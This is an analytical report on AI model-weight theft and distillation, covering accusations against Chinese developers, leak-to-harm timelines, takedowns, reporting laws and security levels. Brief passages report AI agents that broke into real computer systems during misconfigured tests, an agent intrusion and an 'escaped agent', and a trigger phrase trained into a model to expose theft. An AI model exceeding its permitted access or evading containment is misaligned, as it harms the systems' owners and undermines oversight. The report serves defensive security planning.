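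Distillation is also slower than theft and easier to detect. Anthropic says Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At that rate, the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would take about 50 days, whereas 7.72 terabytes of weights can be copied out of a network in 17 hours at 1 gigabit per second. Anthropic also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning to make distillation harder, but someone with the weights could record the full reasoning for as many questions as their machines could handle.

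American accusations of model copying escalated during 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that people at DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, The Next Web reports. On 23 April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based groups of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

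On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They were more careful about the state's role, writing only that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

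Anthropic's September report gives figures for several of the accused companies. Because the periods differ, the daily averages are easier to compare:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
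| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

None of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment from The Next Web or other reporters, but a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory an attack on the country's AI development. The Insider's Russian-language article *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the claims had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures.

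It is unclear whether distillation breaks the law. It violates the American companies' terms of service, but breach of contract is a weaker charge than theft. Critics also think the companies' own record weakens their complaint. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

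### The dispute over Kimi K3

The sharpest dispute concerns Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot launched in mid-July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of building it by distilling Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 came out, and joked that training a new frontier model that fast would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusation reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

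Xian's argument is a good one against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. The first stage of training takes months, so K3's must have begun before Fable's release. But Fable's answers could still have made a smaller contribution in the later stages, when developers usually apply distillation. The argument also doesn't cover older Claude models. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, mostly to Opus models, and had saved at least some of the answers for training.

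That finding also complicates a July report in The Insider that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had found K3 identifying itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. A model trained on Claude's output would naturally do this. But if Moonshot was passing some requests to Claude at the time, some of those answers may have come from Claude itself. The public weights, available since 27 July, allow a cleaner test because a downloaded copy can't forward requests to Claude.

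Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to changes in its architecture. China's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) likewise cites the short interval between the two releases and the lack of evidence. It adds that distillation is common and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. These last two points may be true, but they would excuse distillation rather than show that Moonshot hadn't done it.

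If Anthropic's detailed account is accurate, Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers. Kratsios' narrower claim about Fable has less public support. How much any such training contributed to K3 is still unknown.

### What happens to the lead if distillation stops

Estimates of distillation's overall effect vary widely. 80,000 Hours reports that, based on computing power alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones, and that the Institute for Progress, a research group, thinks distillation closes roughly half of the gap. Toner told senators in April that distillation's importance wasn't clear from public information and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies kept up. She also credited the companies' own researchers.

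The best evidence that distillation matters is Zhipu's delay in releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, after American companies began blocking the practice. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story of 26 November in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that better safeguards against distillation partly explain why Zhipu missed its planned date. A new American rule on renting advanced chips abroad could delay the model further. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

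The chip rule took effect on 19 November, and some overseas data centres that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocks on distillation to slow intermediate releases first. He expects the chip limits to affect the larger training runs behind new flagships.

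Slower open releases would give a stolen model a longer lead. If a developer releases a model every six months, its latest one is three months old on average. With a year between releases, the average age rises to six months. If Moonshot alone determined the lag, this change would lengthen it from four months to about seven, though other developers' releases would offset some of the increase. A company that blocks distillation therefore makes its weights more valuable to steal, both because rivals lose that cheaper option and because open models take longer to catch up.

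## What can still be done in the first hours, days and weeks

A takedown or warning helps only if it comes before the event it is meant to prevent, so responders need one timeline that adds up the separate intervals. Two cases cover much of the range: a public leak of a model that fits on one server, and a state's secret theft of a model with several trillion parameters.

### Two timelines

The leaked model has 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, or 500 gigabytes. It fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators, and one copy takes 11 hours to download at 100 Mbit/s. The stolen model takes up 7.72 terabytes. burner22 claimed this size for Numbat, and it is reasonable to plan for even if those files are fake. The timeline starts when someone posts the files for the leaked model, and when the thief begins copying for the stolen one.

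| Event | Public leak, low | Public leak, middle | Public leak, high | State theft, low | State theft, middle | State theft, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knows | 7 hours | 1 day | 4 days | 11 days | 14 months | 19 months, or never |
| Copies beyond recall | 3 hours | 30 hours | 3 days | 2 hours | 7 days | 11 weeks |
| Model running | 1 day | 1 week | 11 weeks | 1 day | 3 weeks | 24 weeks |
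| Refusals gone | 1 day | 9 days | 13 weeks | 1 day | 23 days | 6 months |
| First serious harm | 11 days | 37 days | 10 months | 3 days | 51 days | 21 months |

For the public leak, the times to get the model running are how long volunteers took with Kimi K3, Grok-1 and Qwen3-Next. Copies count as beyond recall once a removal campaign has only a 50% chance of removing them all. The low value assumes that downloaders have connections of 1 gigabit per second (1 Gbit/s). The other two values assume household connections, and the high value also assumes that the campaign misses only one copy in 100.

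The state theft scenario assumes that the thief copies the weights at 10 Gbit/s, 100 Mbit/s or a cautious 100 gigabytes a day. Once one complete copy is in the state's own data centre, it cannot be recalled. The low estimate of the time to first use assumes that the state also took the developer's inference code and owns the right chips, and the high estimate assumes an unfamiliar design. In both cases, the model's refusals last a few hours, two days or two weeks after it first runs.

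The harm estimates are the weakest. For the public leak they add 10 days (from EternalBlue's publication to its earliest probable criminal use), 28 days (WannaCry) or seven months (the criminal chatbots built on LLaMA). For the state they add 34 hours (one extortion group's AI-run campaign), 28 days or 15 months (the Chinese military's ChatBIT). The longest delays already include the time people needed to get LLaMA running, so the high totals count some of that time twice. Harm comes sooner if a holder uses requests that the model never refused.

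Few leaks would go from posting to harm as quickly as the sum of the low values. If each of the three steps had a one-in-ten chance of going as fast as its low value, and the steps were independent, all three would do so one time in 1,000. The steps aren't fully independent, because a familiar design speeds up two of them, but the outer columns are still better read as limits than as forecasts.

In the middle case of the public leak, the developer learns of the leak about six hours before the copies can no longer be recalled, while in the middle case of the state theft, it learns of the theft about a year after the first harm. The one-year figure rests largely on SolarWinds, an exceptional case, but even the low value of 11 days falls after the copying ends in two of the three columns.

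### Stopping the copying

Only cutting off the transfer can prevent the loss altogether. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has new tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and to pause the model automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. OpenAI built them to watch its own agents rather than human thieves. Half an hour is still a useful yardstick for how much a thief could copy before anyone reacts:

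| Speed of copying | Copied in 30 minutes | Share of the 500 GB model | Share of the 7.72 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 2,250 GB | All of it, within 7 minutes | 29% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 225 GB | 45% | 3% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22.5 GB | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 GB a day | 2.1 GB | 0.4% | 0.03% |

An alarm that stops the copying within half an hour would therefore save most of a very large model even from a fast thief, but could easily be too late for a model that fits on one server. A thief who copies only 100 gigabytes a day gives responders weeks to act, but the alarm might not go off, because he copies slowly to keep the traffic from being noticed.

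Investigators sometimes leave an intruder connected for a while to find out who the intruder is and what else they control. This isn't worth the risk when the intruder can reach model weights, because they may copy hundreds of gigabytes every hour. Cutting the connection interrupts some of the developer's work if the alarm is false, and warns a real intruder that they have been detected, but both are minor harms compared with the theft of a complete copy.

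The developer's best chance to stop a leak may come before the copying starts. An intruder first has to get into the network, move through it to the weights and defeat any encryption, and a careful one does this slowly. Rodriguez and Harris give the example of the SolarWinds malware, which stayed dormant for about two weeks before it contacted its operators. A developer that found such malware during those two weeks would have caught it before any weights were stolen.

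Anthropic now blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Fortune reports, and began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. Such blocks fail when misconfigured. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes tests with an outside partner in which an error left the environment online despite instructions to disable web access. Four models got into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. The tests did not involve stolen weights, but a thief with a 1 Gbit/s connection could copy 7.72 terabytes about twice in 34 hours. An alarm on outbound traffic should therefore not depend on the same settings as the block.

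The developer can usually tell from network records whether the cutoff came too late. If the unexplained outbound traffic adds up to the size of the compressed weights, the thief probably has them all. The developer also has to assume this if the records are missing or an employee could have carried out a disk.

Responders also need a secure way to talk, because a thief with access to the company's internal chat could read their plan for catching him as they write it. In October 2026 the newsletter thezvi reported that friendly hackers testing Anthropic's defences had got into its internal chat service, Slack, through flaws in other companies' software.

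### Taking down posts and searching the clouds

Once the files are public, the developer has perhaps a day when takedowns could still remove every copy. In the middle case it has six hours, which is enough time to write to the main hosts but not to argue with them. A campaign that removes 90% of the 500-gigabyte copies sets the spread back by about 37 hours. If people are still sharing complete copies by torrent the next day, or if smaller versions appear under other names, full removal has failed. Later takedowns can only make the model harder for casual users to find.

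The developer can ask cloud providers whether anyone is running the model on rented machines. It can do this after a public leak or after a secret theft, when there is no post to take down. A provider might look for files with known fingerprints, or for a customer whose stored data matches the model's size and layout. A customer who encrypts his storage or re-quantizes the weights defeats most of these checks, and many providers promise not to look inside customers' machines.

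False alarms are a bigger problem for providers than customers who evade detection. Suppose 10,000 customers rent servers big enough for the leaked model, one of them is running it, and the provider's check wrongly flags 1% of the others. The check will flag about 100 innocent customers. The search is more practical for the 7.72-terabyte model, which needs at least 27 of the 288-gigabyte accelerators, because fewer customers rent that many. But it won't find a state that runs the model in its own data centres.

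Cloud searches probably work best against someone who sells access to the leaked model. The developer can buy an account, compare the answers with its own model's and give the cloud provider evidence about a particular customer. If the service reappears within days on another provider, the seller still has the weights and the takedown has only made him switch providers. A search that finds nobody is weak evidence that the model isn't being used, because the thief could be running it on his own machines.

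### Warning defenders

Warnings can still prevent harm after the copies can no longer be recalled. The developer can use the original model to look for flaws in widely used software and report them to its maintainers. In the middle case for a public leak, this work could start on the first day and continue for five weeks before a serious attack. If the model is good at biology, companies that make DNA to order could also check suspicious orders more closely.

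EternalBlue shows that an early warning can help but doesn't protect everyone. The NSA reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw EternalBlue exploits after learning that someone had taken its tools, which is why a fix existed before the leak. WannaCry still spread through organisations that had not installed the fix.

Rushing out fixes has its own risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, roughly 40 times as many as WannaCry infected, though the crashes destroyed no data. Hospitals and power companies test updates before installing them to avoid such failures, so if a developer reports hundreds of urgent flaws to them at once, they may fix none quickly. The developer should rank the flaws by how easily the leaked model finds them. An attack through a flaw that already had a fix is the clearest sign of failure.

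A developer that takes 14 months to discover that a state stole its model needs to send a different warning. Free models have probably caught up with the stolen one by then, so the developer should ask defenders to search their networks for backdoors that intruders installed in the early months. Defenders can do this only if they still have the network logs from that period, and an organisation that deletes its logs after a year would already have lost the first two months.

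### Pressing a state that holds the weights

A developer or government pressing a state to delete the weights is in a weak position, because nobody can check that the state has deleted every copy. The state may also deny having any. The developer or its government first needs good evidence that the state has them, and showing that evidence may reveal how it was obtained.

An earlier agreement had mixed results. In September 2015 the United States and China each promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. At best, the agreement reduced new thefts for a few years, and it did not recover anything Chinese groups had already taken.

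A government might do better to ask a state that has stolen a dangerous model to guard it well, since that state also has reasons to keep it from criminals and from other states. If each holder has a 5% chance per year of losing the weights to someone else, the chance that at least one of two holders loses them is nearly 10% per year (1 − 0.95²). Better security in the other state would lower that figure without requiring it to give up its copy, although it would have to half-admit that it has one.

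The two governments now have a place for such a conversation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the steps the White House took during Xi Jinping's state visit in September to set up an incident hotline with China. A hotline is most useful when both sides are at risk, for example if criminals post a model that can attack either country's hospitals, or if one side's agents break into the other's systems by accident. It is less useful when one government has secretly stolen a model, because that government won't report the theft. Even then, the victim could use the hotline to ask a question privately, which may be easier to answer than a public accusation.

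Failure here is hard to detect. The state's own models may suddenly improve, or start to respond to a secret phrase that the developer trained into the original. But a state that uses the stolen model only for spying may show neither sign, whether or not it has promised anything.

### What the law requires, and by when

Three sets of rules require developers to report serious incidents by a deadline. The rules define an incident differently, so the shortest deadlines don't necessarily lead to the earliest reports.

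California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. According to the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to model weights or their exfiltration (copying out of the company's control) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in "death or bodily injury".

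This condition removes most of the law's value as a warning of theft. Read literally, it also limits the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that already meet the definition. If a thief took a model that could help with a biological attack, the developer would not have to report the theft to California under the theft clause until someone was hurt. Harm from a catastrophe counts separately, but only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, so it covers prevention better than response.

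New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 72 hours can start as soon as a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it can't delay the report just by prolonging its investigation.

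The act lists unauthorised access to weights and exfiltration, but Wiley's lawyers note that the final version took some key definitions from California. If this is one of them, the injury condition came with it, and companies can't be sure that theft alone is reportable in New York. The earlier text was broader. According to the National Law Review's summary, it included theft, "inadvertent release" and escape of model weights, so it would also have covered a leak with no break-in. It required only evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

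The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers weight theft most clearly. It gives signatories five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, even if no one has been injured. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would close the American gap. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that under the bill, unauthorised access to weights would have to be reported within 72 hours, even if nobody was harmed. The post adds that the bill would let the government see a great deal but act only on large events.

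In the middle case of the public leak, where the developer learns of it on day 1 and the first serious harm comes on day 37, reports would fall due on these days:

| Rule | Deadline | Is weight theft covered? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Only if someone dies or is injured | Day 52, or day 38 if danger is imminent, and only if the harm is an injury |
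| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Yes, but probably on the same condition | Day 4, or day 40 if the condition applies |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | Yes | Day 6 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Yes | Day 4 |

None of these dates comes before the 30-hour point, after which the copies can no longer be recalled. In the middle case of the state theft, they all fall more than a year after the copying, because no deadline can start until the developer knows or suspects something.

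American senators asked companies in April whether they had a policy of notifying the government, even without a legal duty, when they only suspect that a foreign-linked actor has copied weights. Their letter, printed in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), required any company without a policy to explain why. The senators also asked how many people could access the weights and how that number had changed. They set a deadline of 26 May.

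### Whether late notice is worth having

Developers can take months to notify governments of an incident. One of OpenAI's agents carried out an intrusion on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI did not tell Australia until 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI may not have known about the intrusion for some of that time, and an escaped agent isn't a stolen model. But if a developer waited 84 days to give notice of a public leak, in the middle case the notice would arrive 47 days after the first serious harm.

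One can argue that giving notice after the weights have spread irreversibly is hardly worth the trouble, because it can't bring back any copies. If the thief is a spy, he can hide his tracks once he learns that the theft has been discovered. If the files are on an obscure site, an announcement leads people to look for them, as Presser's widely read post about LLaMA probably did. Early reports are also often wrong, as the first ones about the Fireworks breach were. And if developers must report every suspicion, officials may spend their time on fakes like Numbat while the developer's best engineers fill in forms.

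These are good reasons to be careful about whom to tell, but poor reasons to tell nobody. Most of the harm in both timelines comes after the copies are beyond recall, and it depends on what other people do in the meantime. A simple model of software updates gives an idea of how much a few days matter. Suppose the warning leads to a fix on the day it arrives, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the fix every 30 days:

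share still vulnerable = 0.5^(days since the fix / 30)

With an attack on day 37, the results are:

| Day of the warning | Still vulnerable on day 37 |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | 44% |
| Day 4 (72 hours after discovery) | 47% |
| Day 6 (5 days after discovery) | 49% |
| Day 16 (15 days after discovery) | 62% |
| After day 37 | 100% |

The 30-day figure is invented, and real fixes take time to write. Still, a five-day reporting deadline is only slightly worse than a 72-hour one, while a 15-day deadline leaves noticeably more computers open to attack. Requiring injury before an incident must be reported can remove the benefit completely. Lawmakers who want useful warnings should therefore focus more on how they define an incident than on a day or two in the deadline.

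Making the first notice confidential would also remove much of the objection. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and lets officials consider security before they pass a report on. But SB 53 only allows the state to forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't require this, and software makers, hospitals and other countries aren't on the list. After a suspected state theft, a confidential warning to the government and a few defenders would provide most of the benefit without alerting the thief. If the leak is public, there is nothing to hide, so the developer may as well warn everyone at once.

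Late notice, even after 14 months, can also prevent the next theft. A group that got into one AI company will probably try the same method on others, and those companies can search for it only if someone describes it to them.

### Buying time beforehand

Every response after a theft works within hours or weeks that the developer's earlier security has largely fixed. In 2024 RAND published a scale for that security, in the report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo's team had interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, cybersecurity and national security. They defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop:

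| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
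| SL5 | Leading states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Preventing a leak like LLaMA's, by someone with permitted access, requires SL3. Stopping the state in the second timeline would require SL4, or SL5 if it wanted the model badly enough. RAND's team thought no company could reach SL5 at the time and that doing so would take help from national-security agencies. Even the right level stops only most attempts, so a company that reaches it still needs a plan for when its weights get out.

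The top levels are hard to reach because attackers have so many ways in. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary of the RAND report, counts 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, from stolen passwords and bribed employees to discarded equipment. One weakness is extra copies of the weights that nobody monitors, and the remedy is simply to find and delete them. Other weaknesses are slow to fix. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the software for training models is "shockingly insecure", and that some of it comes with a note that it isn't meant for secure environments.

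The most direct way to slow a theft of weights is to limit how much data servers can send out. A server that answers customers sends out little. The umans.ai server described earlier produced about 48 million tokens a day, or about 0.2 gigabytes of text at 4 bytes per token. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would not affect its customers, but a thief would need 21 years to get 7.72 terabytes out through it. A thief who controlled 1,000 such servers would need less than eight days, so the company has to monitor the total as well as each machine. A cap also would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a hard drive. Anthropic announced limits of this general kind in May 2025.

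A developer can also put off creating the weights until it can protect them. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 that it had delayed pre-training a new base model to strengthen its protection against theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the filing's description of the delay as "more than a month" and treats it as the same delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company is also moving over 100 employees from pre-training to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

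Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and that seems a fair reading. NDTV reports that the prospectus also warned investors that such pauses could cost revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

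Whether six weeks is a good price depends on how much safer they make the weights. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and a delay costs the same amount of lead as its own length, the delay pays for itself when:

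reduction in the chance of theft > length of the delay / length of the lead

Six weeks is about 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a 12-month lead. If only the race with China mattered, the new security would have to lower the chance of theft by 12 to 23 percentage points to justify the delay, which is a lot for six weeks' work. The required reduction is smaller if we also count the harm a thief could do with the model and any protection the same work gives to later models. The delay would be harder to justify if the company could do the work just as well during training, though an early checkpoint would then exist on the less secure system.

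Slowing down in other ways can make theft more attractive, because a thief would ignore any required wait. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop a more capable one, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If a state began copying the model on the day training ended and got it running in three weeks, as in the middle case, Anthropic would already have been using it for a week under its 14-day rule. Under a 60-day or 90-day rule, the state could start using it for AI research 39 or 69 days before the company that built it.
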